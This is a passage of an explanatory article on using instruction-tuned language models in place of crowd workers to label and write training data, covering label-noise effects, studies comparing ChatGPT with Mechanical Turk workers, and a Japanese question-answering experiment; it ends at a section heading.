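# Using instruction-tuned language models instead of crowd workers to produce training data: how good the data is and where it fails

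## What crowd workers did, and how a machine replacement is tested

A text classifier or question-answering system learns from training data, which consists of texts paired with the answers the system should learn to give. From the late 2000s, researchers and companies bought much of this data from crowd workers, who do small tasks for small payments through a website. Instruction-tuned models, which are language models further trained to carry out requests written in plain language, can now do many of these tasks for a fraction of the price. A team that switches needs to know whether a system trained on machine-made data will work as well as one trained on data from people. That depends on the task, the prompt and the amount of data, and heavily on the kind of mistakes the data contains.

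### Crowd work and its decline

The best-known marketplace was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in late 2005. Employers, called requesters, posted tasks and workers picked them up. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site for full-time work, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people were signed up at one time. Kauffman lists surveys, data collection, content moderation and AI training among the tasks.

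A labelling task might show one comment and ask whether it was hostile. The worker accepted the task, filled in an answer, pressed "Submit" and got another like it, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's help pages. The requester then approved or rejected the answer. Software could handle the requester's side. An early description in ACM Queue compared the exchange to a remote procedure call, in which a program sends a request to another computer and gets a result back, except that a person produced the result. Tasks paid a few cents each, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The Straits Times' *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026) describes an American warehouse worker who made US$5 to US$7 an hour doing these tasks in the mid-2010s.

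People who work fast for a few cents make mistakes, so requesters commonly gave each item (such as a comment, or a question with its answer) to several workers and took the majority vote. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote of three workers is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases, and that of five in 94.2%. Voting doesn't help when the workers all make the same mistake, such as taking an ironic comment literally.

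Requesters also measured how often workers agreed, but raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare. Two workers who each mark a random 10% of comments as hostile will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus chance agreement. If two workers each mark 10% of comments as hostile and agree on 90% of all comments, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but works with any number of workers and can be calculated when some answers are missing.

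A high score on either statistic does not prove that the labels are correct. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on older research into how people code texts. That research attributes disagreement partly to temporary causes, such as fatigue, and partly to stable ones, such as an ambiguous codebook or a coder's fixed bias. Adding more coders to the vote helps with fatigue but does little about an ambiguous codebook, because they all use the same one.

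Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Two other Amazon services for labelling and human review, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, lost access to its workers the same day, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Amazon's notice mentioned only a routine assessment of its services. A column in The Straits Times gives the more obvious explanation, that language models had become good enough to do many of the simple tasks.

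Paid data work has moved from simple tasks, such as sorting comments into hostile and harmless, towards work for people with professional training. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, or roughly $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers in October.

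### Crowd workers who used language models

Crowd workers had begun using language models to do their tasks well before Amazon closed Mechanical Turk. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West reported paying workers on the site one dollar to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, and collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. To find out which of these a language model had written, they trained a detector on summaries people had written for a 2019 study and summaries ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The detector correctly classified 99% of the examples held back from training.

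At the ordinary threshold, the detector flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries, or 46% (95% confidence interval 31% to 61%). When the team required a predicted probability of 98%, the detector still flagged 15, or 33% (interval 20% to 45%). Keystroke logs supported these results. The detector flagged none of the five summaries that workers typed without pasting anything, and ten of the 13 in which workers pasted text that barely overlapped with the original abstract. Still, 46 summaries is a small sample, and the team chose summarising partly because language models do it easily.

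Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) followed up within weeks with *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform built for academic research, and estimated that about a third used a model. In a second round with 720 workers, they asked some of them not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image, which made copying harder. The estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. The summaries suspected of being model-written kept more of the essential keywords than the human summaries did (40% against 31%), but they resembled one another more.

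Later estimates run from 1% to 84%, depending on the platform and method. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged respondents who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least as often as there were open questions, or who admitted to using a model. They flagged 8% of 50 respondents on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, and 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk respondents came from closely related internet addresses, so organised fraud may account for part of the figure. Retraction Watch reported in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that another research team found signs of chatbots in 16% of Mechanical Turk data and very little on most other platforms. Those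 answers probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

The most direct measurement comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly against 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions. About 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which is the format of a labelling task. The count excludes other chatbots, which three quarters of the workers also used, so the true rate could be higher.

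All this makes the human baseline in a comparison less reliable. Human data from before late 2022 predates ChatGPT, and a Prolific sample with 1% assistance is hardly affected. But some of the labels that a team bought on Mechanical Turk in 2023 or later may have come from another language model. If a machine matches those labels, that is weaker evidence than it seems that it matches human work.

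### From prompt to gold set

A language model can replace crowd workers in two ways. It can label existing texts, such as by sorting real comments into hostile and harmless, or it can write new items, such as an invented hostile comment or a question and answer about a given paragraph. Labelling is less risky where raw text is plentiful. A model that also writes the texts can be wrong about what real texts look like, not just about the labels, as Lu and Smith (2025) note in passing in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*. Writing new items is the solution when suitable texts do not exist or when the data has to consist of questions that nobody has asked yet.

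The steps are much the same in both cases. A team writes a prompt that describes the task and may include worked examples, called shots. A zero-shot prompt has no examples and a one-shot prompt has one. A large instruction-tuned model, the teacher model, then labels or writes items in bulk. The team filters out bad items and trains a student model on the rest. The student is usually much smaller than the teacher, so it costs little to run on millions of texts. Finally, the team scores the student on the gold set, a set of carefully labelled items held back from training.

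Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used this method to train a model that routes and sorts messages. They prompted the teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, to write short messages to which a given answer would be correct, such as messages that belong to a certain department. They then gave it each message and the list of possible answers without marking which answer was intended, and kept the item only if the teacher chose the intended one. That left 2,818 items for training and 1,065 for testing. The student has about 395 million parameters and picks an option without writing any text.

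The same teacher wrote the test items in their gold set and no person labelled anything, a weakness that Khan and Misri acknowledge. Any mistake the teacher makes consistently will also appear in the test, where it counts as the right answer. As a check, they had a model from a different family label the test items, and its labels differed on 3.5% of them. A gold set carefully labelled by people is a better safeguard, and teams should pay for one even if they cut other human work.

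Researchers score machine-made data at two points in this process. Label accuracy is the share of the teacher's labels that agree with the gold labels. Downstream performance is the student's score on the gold set after training. Label accuracy is quick to measure, and the well-known comparison of ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on tweets and news reported it without training a student. Downstream performance takes more work to measure, but most buyers of training data want to know how well a model trained on the data will perform. It is also the natural measure for newly written items, which have no existing gold labels to check against.

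The choice of score matters too. On a gold set with 10% hostile comments, a student that labels every comment harmless is 90% accurate but useless. Macro-F1 gives such a student a low score because it is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The F1 for a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of items given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of items deserving the label that get it. This student gets an F1 of 0.95 on harmless comments and 0 on hostile ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

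Lu and Smith show how much the two scores can differ. They took four datasets with gold labels, used three-shot prompts to have two small teacher models relabel the training texts, and trained the same student, RoBERTa-base, five times on each set of labels. The table gives the student's average accuracy and macro-F1, in percent.

| Task | Gold labels | 3-billion-parameter teacher | 7-billion-parameter teacher |
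|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |
| Product categories | 96.3 / 96.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 92.7 / 92.9 |
| Political stance in manifestos | 83.6 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 91.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 65.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 |

Using machine labels barely reduced performance on film reviews. On tweets, the larger teacher's labels lowered accuracy by 7 points and macro-F1 by 19. Macro-F1 fell further because both the teacher and the student did badly on the rare classes. The larger teacher also did worse than the smaller one on tweets, though its five runs varied so much that this may be chance. Both teachers are weak by the standards of late 2026, and the size of these gaps will not carry over to current models. The order of the tasks, with simple sentiment at the top and political stance near the bottom,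 is more likely to carry over.

A fair comparison also has to specify how much data each source supplies. If three crowd votes on a comment cost 15 cents and a teacher model's label costs a twentieth of a cent, $150 buys crowd labels for 1,000 comments or machine labels for 300,000. A comparison at matched size uses 1,000 items from each source and shows which produces better items. A comparison at matched cost uses 1,000 crowd items and 300,000 machine items and shows which source is the better purchase. The results can differ, because 300,000 machine labels may be more useful than 1,000 better crowd labels.

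Crowd workers will not always lose to a cheaper machine, because each extra item tends to improve the student model less. Khan and Misri's student scored 69.4% before any training on their data, 74.3% after 143 items, 84.8% after 1,413 and 86.9% after all 2,818, and the last 700 or so items added nothing measurable. Once the score levels off, there is little benefit in a lower price per item, since the extra items it pays for barely help.

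### Random and systematic error

A student can turn out better than its labels. Take a task with two labels, hostile and harmless, and let p be the true chance that a comment of a certain kind is hostile. Now flip a fraction e of all the labels at random, whatever the comments are about. A comment can end up with the label "hostile" because it was hostile and kept its label, which has probability p(1 − e), or because it was harmless and got flipped, which has probability (1 − p)e. The observed chance q of a hostile label is the sum:

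q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from each side gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). If e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so q is on the same side of one half as p. With a fifth of the labels flipped, a true chance of 0.9 becomes an observed 0.74, and a true chance of 0.3 becomes 0.38. A student that predicts the more common label for each kind of comment therefore makes the same predictions as it would with perfect labels. If most comments are clearly hostile or clearly harmless, labels that are 80% accurate can train a student that is right nearly all the time.

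This takes more data because the distance from one half shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, and the number of items needed to detect a distance is inversely proportional to its square. The student needs about 2.8 times as many items at e = 0.2 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4.

Khan and Misri tested this by deliberately corrupting their training labels. Replacing 10% of them with random wrong answers made no detectable difference (a change of −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.4). Replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7. Many of their questions have three or more options, so the wrong answers are spread out and the right one keeps a bigger lead than it would with two labels. Judging by their learning curve, training on all 2,818 items with a fifth of the labels wrong worked about as well as training on somewhere between 987 and 1,413 clean ones.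 The flawed items would therefore be much better value if they were a hundred times cheaper. The student's average confidence also fell below its accuracy in every noisy run, as the formula would suggest, since q is closer to one half than p is. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

The derivation requires that label flips depend on neither the true label nor the content. Suppose a teacher marks 30% of harmless comments as hostile but never marks a hostile comment as harmless. If a fraction p of some kind of comment is hostile, the teacher labels a fraction q = 0.3 + 0.7p as hostile, which passes one half at p = 0.29. A kind of comment that is harmless 70% of the time is then labeled hostile 51% of the time, and the student will label it hostile.

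Errors do more harm when they are concentrated on one subject. In an invented example, a teacher labels 1,000 comments, of which 100 mention borders. Half of those 100 are harmless, but the teacher marks them all as hostile. It labels everything else correctly, so its accuracy is 95%, which most teams would accept. The student learns to mark any comment that mentions borders as hostile, so it gets every harmless one wrong. Labeling another 10,000 comments with the same teacher adds about 1,000 on borders, all marked hostile, which reinforces this error. Over-flagging of comments about borders also occurred in a real comparison on TikTok comments.

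If the same 50 mistakes had been spread at random, about five would have been on border comments, and the student would have been trained on the correct label for nearly all the harmless ones. Label accuracy is 95% in both cases. The difference would show up only on a gold set with enough border comments, and only if those comments were scored separately.

Lu and Smith express the same point in general terms. Write P for the true chances of each label given a text, P_S for the chances with which the teacher assigns them, and P̂ for what the student ends up believing. The student's expected error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another), splits approximately into two parts:

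error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

The first part is the gap between the teacher's labels and the truth, which does not depend on the number of items. The second is the student's failure to learn the teacher's labels, which more data reduces. Lu and Smith use this to explain why their students stopped improving early. The formula is a little too pessimistic about random flips, which also move P_S away from P but do not change the student's choices. It is exactly right for the border comments. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, a 2024 paper on classifiers trained with machine labels, also concludes from practice that such classifiers are workable and cheap, but that training them does not correct bias in the teacher's labels.

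Teacher models' real mistakes look more like the border comments example than like random errors. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compares zero-shot labels from Llama-3-70b with simulated noise on a dataset of relations between words. The overall error rates were similar, but the teacher's accuracy varied more from class to class than the simulated noise did, and its mistakes depended on how the classes were related.

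Khan and Misri tried a mild version of this. They replaced 20% of the labels with the wrong option that the student already tended to confuse with the right one. This lowered the student's score by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random replacements at the same rate. They used the test items to choose these options, which may exaggerate the gap. But four fifths of the labels for every answer were still correct, so the student's task was easier than with the border comments.

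Filtering catches only some of these errors. Khan and Misri point out that a blind second pass cannot remove a mistake that both passes make. Lu and Smith had their teacher model label each text several times, with different few-shot examples each time, and bought human labels for the texts whose labels changed. On the manifestos, this raised the student's accuracy from 71.5% to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% it reached with gold labels. But if a teacher marks every border comment as hostile whichever examples it is given, its labels never change, so this method would not buy human labels for those comments.

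Systematic labeling errors also distort results when researchers use the labels directly in a statistical analysis instead of training a student model on them. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a new drug causes an adverse event, with 10,000 patient records and a true effect of 1.0 on the scale of a logistic regression. One simulated annotator flipped 15% of the labels at random, so it was 85.0% accurate, and its labels gave an estimated effect of 0.62. A second was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the adverse events among patients who took the drug and only 1% among the others. Its labels gave an estimate of 0.37, which makes the drug look far safer than it is. A third was 93.8% accurate but mostly missed events in the comparison group, and its labels gave an estimate of 1.43.

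This simulation concerns statistical estimates rather than the training of a student model. Random label flips don't change a classifier's choices, but they shrink an estimated effect towards zero, which is why the estimate fell from 1.0 to 0.62. Both of the more accurate annotators still gave estimates further from the truth. Yang and Wang found a similar mismatch between accuracy and estimated effect in real data from a literacy trial with 5,494 pupils. Human raters' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44, while scores from eight language models gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the effect closest to 0.44.

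## Labelling tweets and news: ChatGPT against Mechanical Turk workers

The best-known comparison of a language model with crowd workers is *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers labelled the same tweets and news articles, and the researchers checked both sets of labels against those of trained students. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label. The model, GPT-3.5, is now obsolete, but other researchers have since run newer models on the same tweets and tested things that the original study left out.

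### The tasks and the reference labels

The 6,183 texts came in four samples. Most of them concern content moderation, the screening of users' posts by social media companies.

| Sample | Texts | Tasks | ChatGPT's accuracy on relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on content moderation, 2020–21 | 2,382 | Relevance, stance, topic, problem or solution, policy frame | 70% |
| News articles on content moderation, 2020–21 | 1,606 | Relevance, problem or solution | 81% |
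| Tweets by members of the US Congress, 2017–22 | 1,856 | Relevance, policy frame | 83% |
| Tweets on content moderation, January 2023 | 339 | Relevance, problem or solution | 59% |

The relevance task asked whether a text was about content moderation or, for the Congress tweets, about politics. The stance task asked for the writer's attitude to Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The topic task had six options, such as the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. The other two tasks were about framing, the angle from which a text presents its subject. One asked whether the text treated moderation as a problem, a solution or neither, and the other offered fourteen policy frames, such as morality or the economy. The team also tried having people label the news articles for stance, topic and policy frame, but stopped because the articles did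 not suit those categories.

Three political science students supplied the reference labels, working independently from a written codebook. Each text got two labels, and Gilardi and colleagues scored accuracy only on texts where both matched. The students agreed on 79% of texts on average, so about a fifth of the material dropped out, probably the hardest fifth. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested newer models on both agreed and disputed texts. In their more reliable tasks, the models matched a human coder on about 89% of the texts that two other coders agreed on, but on only 66% of the texts those two disagreed on. Accuracy on undisputed texts therefore overstates how well a model, or a worker, would do on all texts.

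The Mechanical Turk workers had to hold Amazon's "Masters" qualification, be in the United States and have at least 50 approved tasks, with an approval rate above 90%. No worker could label more than a fifth of the tweets in a task. Two workers labelled each text, too few for a majority vote, so ChatGPT's lead is over individual workers, not over the majority-vote labels that requesters commonly used. Voting would probably have narrowed the gap, but it would also have made the crowd labels even more expensive.

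ChatGPT received the same instructions as the students and the workers. The team sent each text in a separate chat, with no worked examples or model-specific advice. This made the test harder for ChatGPT than practical use, where a team that wants good labels would adapt the prompt.

ChatGPT's results on relevance were uneven. In an enlarged version of the first sample, which Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) reused in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, 59% of the tweets were relevant. Marking every tweet as relevant would therefore be right 59% of the time, not far below ChatGPT's 70%. ChatGPT did worst on the tweets from January 2023, where it often misjudged those about the suspension of particular users. The original team blamed the lack of examples in the prompt. They had added this sample in case ChatGPT had memorised the older tweets. Memorisation does not seem to explain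 its lead over the workers, because it was still far ahead of them on the problem-or-solution task in the new sample.

ChatGPT's advantage tended to be larger on tasks where the students agreed less often. The correlation was only −0.37, which could easily be chance with so few tasks, but a follow-up by the same group points the same way. Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024), in *Open-source LLMs for text annotation*, ran several freely downloadable models on eleven tasks. On the samples from before 2023, all of these models beat the workers on tasks with three or more classes. The workers did relatively better on tasks with two classes.

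### Agreement between repeated runs

Gilardi and colleagues also reported how often two labels from the same source matched. Two crowd workers agreed on 56% of texts on average, and two trained students on 79%. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label to 91% of texts at the default temperature of 1, and to 97% at 0.2. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.

In April 2023, organisers with Turkopticon, a group for Mechanical Turk workers, replied in Tech Workers Coalition's *Beware the Hype* (2023). They objected that the study covered only tweets (the final version also includes news articles) and that it showed different runs of ChatGPT agreeing with each other. They were right to be wary of that figure. Suppose that ChatGPT calls a certain tweet relevant with probability r. Two independent runs then agree with probability

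r² + (1 − r)²

This formula does not include the true label. If r is 0.95 and the tweet is irrelevant, the two runs agree 90.5% of the time, but each is wrong 95% of the time. A program that marks every tweet as relevant would produce identical labels on every run. Agreement between two people is better, though imperfect, evidence that a label is correct, because their mistakes are partly independent.

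Lowering the temperature automatically increases agreement between runs. When a model chooses between two one-word labels, a temperature of T raises the odds of one label, r/(1 − r), to the power 1/T, where r is that label's probability at a temperature of 1. If r is 0.7, the odds at a temperature of 1 are 2.33 to 1 and two runs agree 58% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, the odds are about 69 to 1 and two runs agree 97% of the time, although the model has no new information about the tweet. When Alizadeh and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.9 to 0.2 for HuggingChat, a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model, its agreement between runs rose from 46.7% to 84.8%. Its accuracy held steady or improved on most tasks, but fell on labelling the 2020–21 tweets for relevance, even as agreement rose. The same happened with GPT-3.5 on that task.

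If the average agreement of 97% between runs applied to the relevance task, where accuracy was 70%, both runs would have given the same wrong answer for more than a quarter of the tweets. These errors are systematic, so repeating the prompt would not reveal them.

ChatGPT can label texts consistently and still get them wrong, as a test of prompt wording shows. In *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, Reiss (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether 234 German website texts were news. He wrote ten versions of the instructions, used two temperatures and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 46,800 requests. At the low temperature, repeats of an identical prompt agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, where the usual threshold is 0.8. Labels from two different versions of the instructions agreed with an average alpha of only 0.43, and the 45 pairs ranged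 from 0.24 to 0.7. Most versions must therefore have been consistently wrong about a good share of the texts.

Two of the prompt versions differed only in whether they used "classify" or "rate". Agreement between their labels stayed at or below 0.6 even when Reiss took the majority label from ten runs of each. Majority voting reduces the randomness of single runs, but it doesn't remove the effect of the wording.

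The setting probably made the problem look worse than it usually is. The texts were full of menus and other website clutter, and the one prompt that Reiss prints in full uses a scale from 0 to 1, which is a vague way to put a yes-or-no question. He did not compare the answers with human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording worked best. In a brief trial with GPT-4, the least stable prompts became much more consistent. But a team that tries only one wording cannot notice the problem unless it checks the labels against a gold set.

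### Training a classifier on the labels

Gilardi and colleagues suggested that cheap labels could be used to create large training sets, but they did not train a student model on theirs. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken trained student models on GPT-4's labels. They collected 14 yes-or-no tasks from five published social science datasets, all from password-protected archives, so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the human labels in training. For each task, they adjusted the prompt on 250 human-labelled texts and had GPT-4 label 1,000 others. They then trained small student models on GPT-4's labels, on human labels for 1,000 texts, or on only 250 human labels, and tested all of them on another 1,000 human-labelled texts.

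Students trained on human labels scored higher in F1 than those trained on GPT-4 labels, by a median of 0.039. BERT, a small language model often used as a student, had a median F1 of 0.62 with human labels and 0.59 with GPT-4 labels. The gap varied widely between tasks, as this selection of BERT's F1 scores shows.

| What the student had to detect | 1,000 human labels | 1,000 GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|
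| Manifesto sentences about the future | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Speeches about immigration | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| References to race or ethnicity in news posts | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| References to gender or sexuality in news posts | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| References to religious groups in news posts | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Tweets that criticise a scientific paper | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| References to political groups in news posts | 0.62 | 0.34 |

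BERT did at least as well with GPT-4's labels as with human labels in six of the 14 tasks, and worse by 0.2 or more in three. A team that relied on the median would badly misjudge those three. The scores may also be noisy, since another student model, RoBERTa, found no true positives in a few tasks, and this happened with human labels as well as with GPT-4's.

GPT-4 applied categories too broadly, and the BERT models trained on its labels learned to do the same. Their median recall was 0.74 and their median precision 0.50, compared with 0.54 and 0.71 for models trained on human labels. In the immigration task, for example, GPT-4 at first marked any speech that mentioned a foreign country. Pangakis and Wolken found this by reading the texts on which GPT-4 and the human coders disagreed, and they corrected the prompt. The bias remained for references to political groups. The model trained on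 GPT-4's labels found 82% of these references, but only 21% of the texts it flagged contained one.

They also tested whether repeated runs can help clean the training data. GPT-4 labelled each text three times, and the labels that stayed the same, about 85% of them, were considerably more accurate than the rest. Agreement between runs therefore helps identify doubtful items, though it cannot establish that a label is right. But discarding the doubtful items did not improve the students (average F1 fell by 0.004). This would be expected if the unstable labels were mostly random errors, which have little effect on students, while the systematic errors remained among the stable labels.

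The comparison may be somewhat unfair to GPT-4 because the human training labels and the gold labels came from the same annotation projects, so any odd habit that a project's coders shared counts as correct in the test. In six of the 14 tasks, these coders were crowd workers, so the gold set measures how well a student model reproduces crowd judgements, which are not necessarily right.

At equal cost, however, GPT-4's labels trained BERT better than human labels did. For one of the datasets, Pangakis and Wolken estimated that 1,000 labels would cost $15 from GPT-4, $124 from crowd workers with three votes per text and $187 from a research assistant. At these prices, 250 crowd-labelled texts cost about $31, twice as much as 1,000 from GPT-4. BERT's median F1 was 0.34 with 250 human labels and 0.59 with 1,000 GPT-4 labels. Training BERT on GPT-4's labels also cost less than having GPT-4 label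 everything. Labelling all 6.2 million tweets in that dataset with GPT-4 would have cost about $9,000, and across the 14 tasks GPT-4's own labels had a median F1 only 0.006 higher than BERT's.

A 2026 study of hostile TikTok comments repeats the downstream comparison with models newer than GPT-4 and new crowd labels.

### The case for careful human labels

If a small number of careful labels is enough, the price of crowd labels is a poor argument against human labelling. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, using tweets from about 360 American news organisations. An earlier version was titled *Chatbots are not reliable text annotators*. Three research assistants labelled 1,000 tweets for whether they were political, and another 1,000 for whether they contained an "exemplar", a person mentioned to illustrate a news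 story. An expert settled disagreements. The team then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on these labels and compared it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models, which labelled a sample of 200 tweets per task directly.

DistilBERT scored highest on both tasks. GPT-4 matched it on political content, but all the language models scored far below it on exemplars. With a generic zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 found only about a tenth of the tweets that contained an exemplar. The research assistants had agreed about equally well on both tasks, with alphas of 0.86 and 0.84, so agreement between people did not predict where the models would fail.

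That very low recall is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do with proper instructions, since the generic prompt gave only the class names. "Exemplar" has a special meaning in this research, and a person who saw only the word would probably fail too. Adding the definition to the prompt generally helped on this task, but only slightly, and the models still did much worse than DistilBERT. The result shows that a team with about 1,000 careful labels may already be able to train a better classifier than a 2023 chatbot. It does not show that crowd labels would have worked as well, because the human labels came from trained assistants, three per tweet.

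Fewer labels can also be useful for fine-tuning the large model itself. Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on labels from their trained annotators, and its accuracy rose by an average of 15.7% with 50 labelled texts and 19.1% with 100. Adding worked examples to the prompt was much less reliable. With two examples per class, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved on six tasks and got worse on five, and the researchers found no pattern in which tasks benefited. They recommend labelling 100 to 250 texts by hand in any case, to measure the model's accuracy on the task.

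### Re-tests with newer models

Pipal and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 and 2026, most of them small and cheap, on 3,962 of the content moderation tweets. Each prompt included two examples per class. They mainly wanted to see how many tweets they could fit into one prompt before quality dropped. Six of the eight models lost less than two points of accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt. With 1,000, the models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba still got more than 83% of the relevance labels right. In 2023, GPT-3.5 got 70% right when labelling one tweet at a time. The comparison is inexact because the newer test used a larger sample and added examples, but the improvement is large. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points with 250 or more tweets per prompt, partly because they returned answers that the software could not read.

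Prices have also fallen: the whole experiment produced 963,151 labels for about $152, or roughly $0.00016 each, a twentieth of the 2023 price. Stance remained hard to measure. Only 35 of the 783 tweets in that task favoured Section 230, and the trained annotators had agreed less on stance than on relevance (a kappa of 0.63 against 0.88).

Nakamura and colleagues ran a broader test on 14 classification tasks from political science, with 100 texts per task. They gave the same codebook to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers, all doctoral students, also coded every text without discussing them. In the seven tasks where the researchers agreed with one another most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the researchers' average alpha was 0.28, and the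 models' alpha with them was between 0.29 and 0.44.

The team also recruited 165 crowd workers, gave each 20 texts from one task, and blocked copying and pasting. In both groups of tasks, the workers agreed with the doctoral students substantially less than the models did. Half of the 20 texts were the ones the models agreed on most and half were the ones they agreed on least, so the size of the gap might differ on a random sample. The 2023 result still holds, and this comparison doesn't assume that any one set of human labels is correct.

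The new data add context to Reiss's finding, because for most models, small changes to the prompt altered the labels mainly on texts that also divided the human coders. Clear classification rules mattered more than devices such as assigning the model a role. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one task with sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three of them rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions, so a more detailed prompt can worsen a small teacher model's labels.

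## Writing question-answer pairs: a Japanese test of prompts and quantity

Writing a question-answer pair for reading comprehension takes more work than choosing a tweet's label from a short list, because someone has to read a passage and think of a question that it answers. English has large collections of such pairs, but most languages have few. Takahashi, Omi and colleagues (2023), in *Training Generative Question-Answering on Synthetic Data Obtained from an Instruct-tuned Model*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could write the pairs in Japanese. They varied the source of the passages, the number of examples in the prompt and the number of pairs per passage, then trained a student model on each of the twelve resulting datasets.

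The best of these students scored almost as well as one trained on human-written pairs, and human judges marked more of its answers correct. But both students were weak, and GPT-3.5 did this well only when given passages from the human dataset.

### The human dataset and its replacement

The human pairs came from JSQuAD, a Japanese dataset that Kurihara, Kawahara and Shibata presented in *JGLUE* (2022). They drew 822 articles at random from the 10,000 in Japanese Wikipedia that a program ranked best by analysing the links between articles. They split these into paragraphs and asked crowd workers to write questions that anyone who understood the paragraph could answer. For example, one paragraph describes the bullet train line between Tokyo and Osaka, and the answer to a question about the fastest travel time in 2020 is "2 hours and 21 minutes". The answers are short stretches of text from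 the paragraph, as in SQuAD, the English dataset on which JSQuAD is modelled. JSQuAD has 63,870 pairs for training, 4,475 for development (choosing settings) and 4,470 for testing.

Takahashi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 passages from three sources: 6,000 random articles from Japanese Wikipedia, 6,000 widely read news articles from May 2022 to May 2023, and the training passages of JSQuAD. They used only the first 300 characters of each passage. According to Takahashi's conference slides, the team made the three sources equal in size before training.

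The team prompted the model to write an answerable question and its answer in polite Japanese, in a machine-readable format. The zero-shot prompt included a template with placeholders, and the one-shot prompt replaced it with a real passage, question and answer. In the team's printed example, the passage is about Japan Airlines, the question is about the company's watchword, and the answer is a full sentence, "JAL's watchword is Go To Cloud." The team requested three pairs per passage in a single prompt.

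The student was a Japanese model with 7 billion parameters that writes its answers freely instead of copying them from the passage. The team fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also fine-tuned a separate copy on JSQuAD's human-written pairs and tested the original model without fine-tuning.

### How BLEU and BERTScore compare answers

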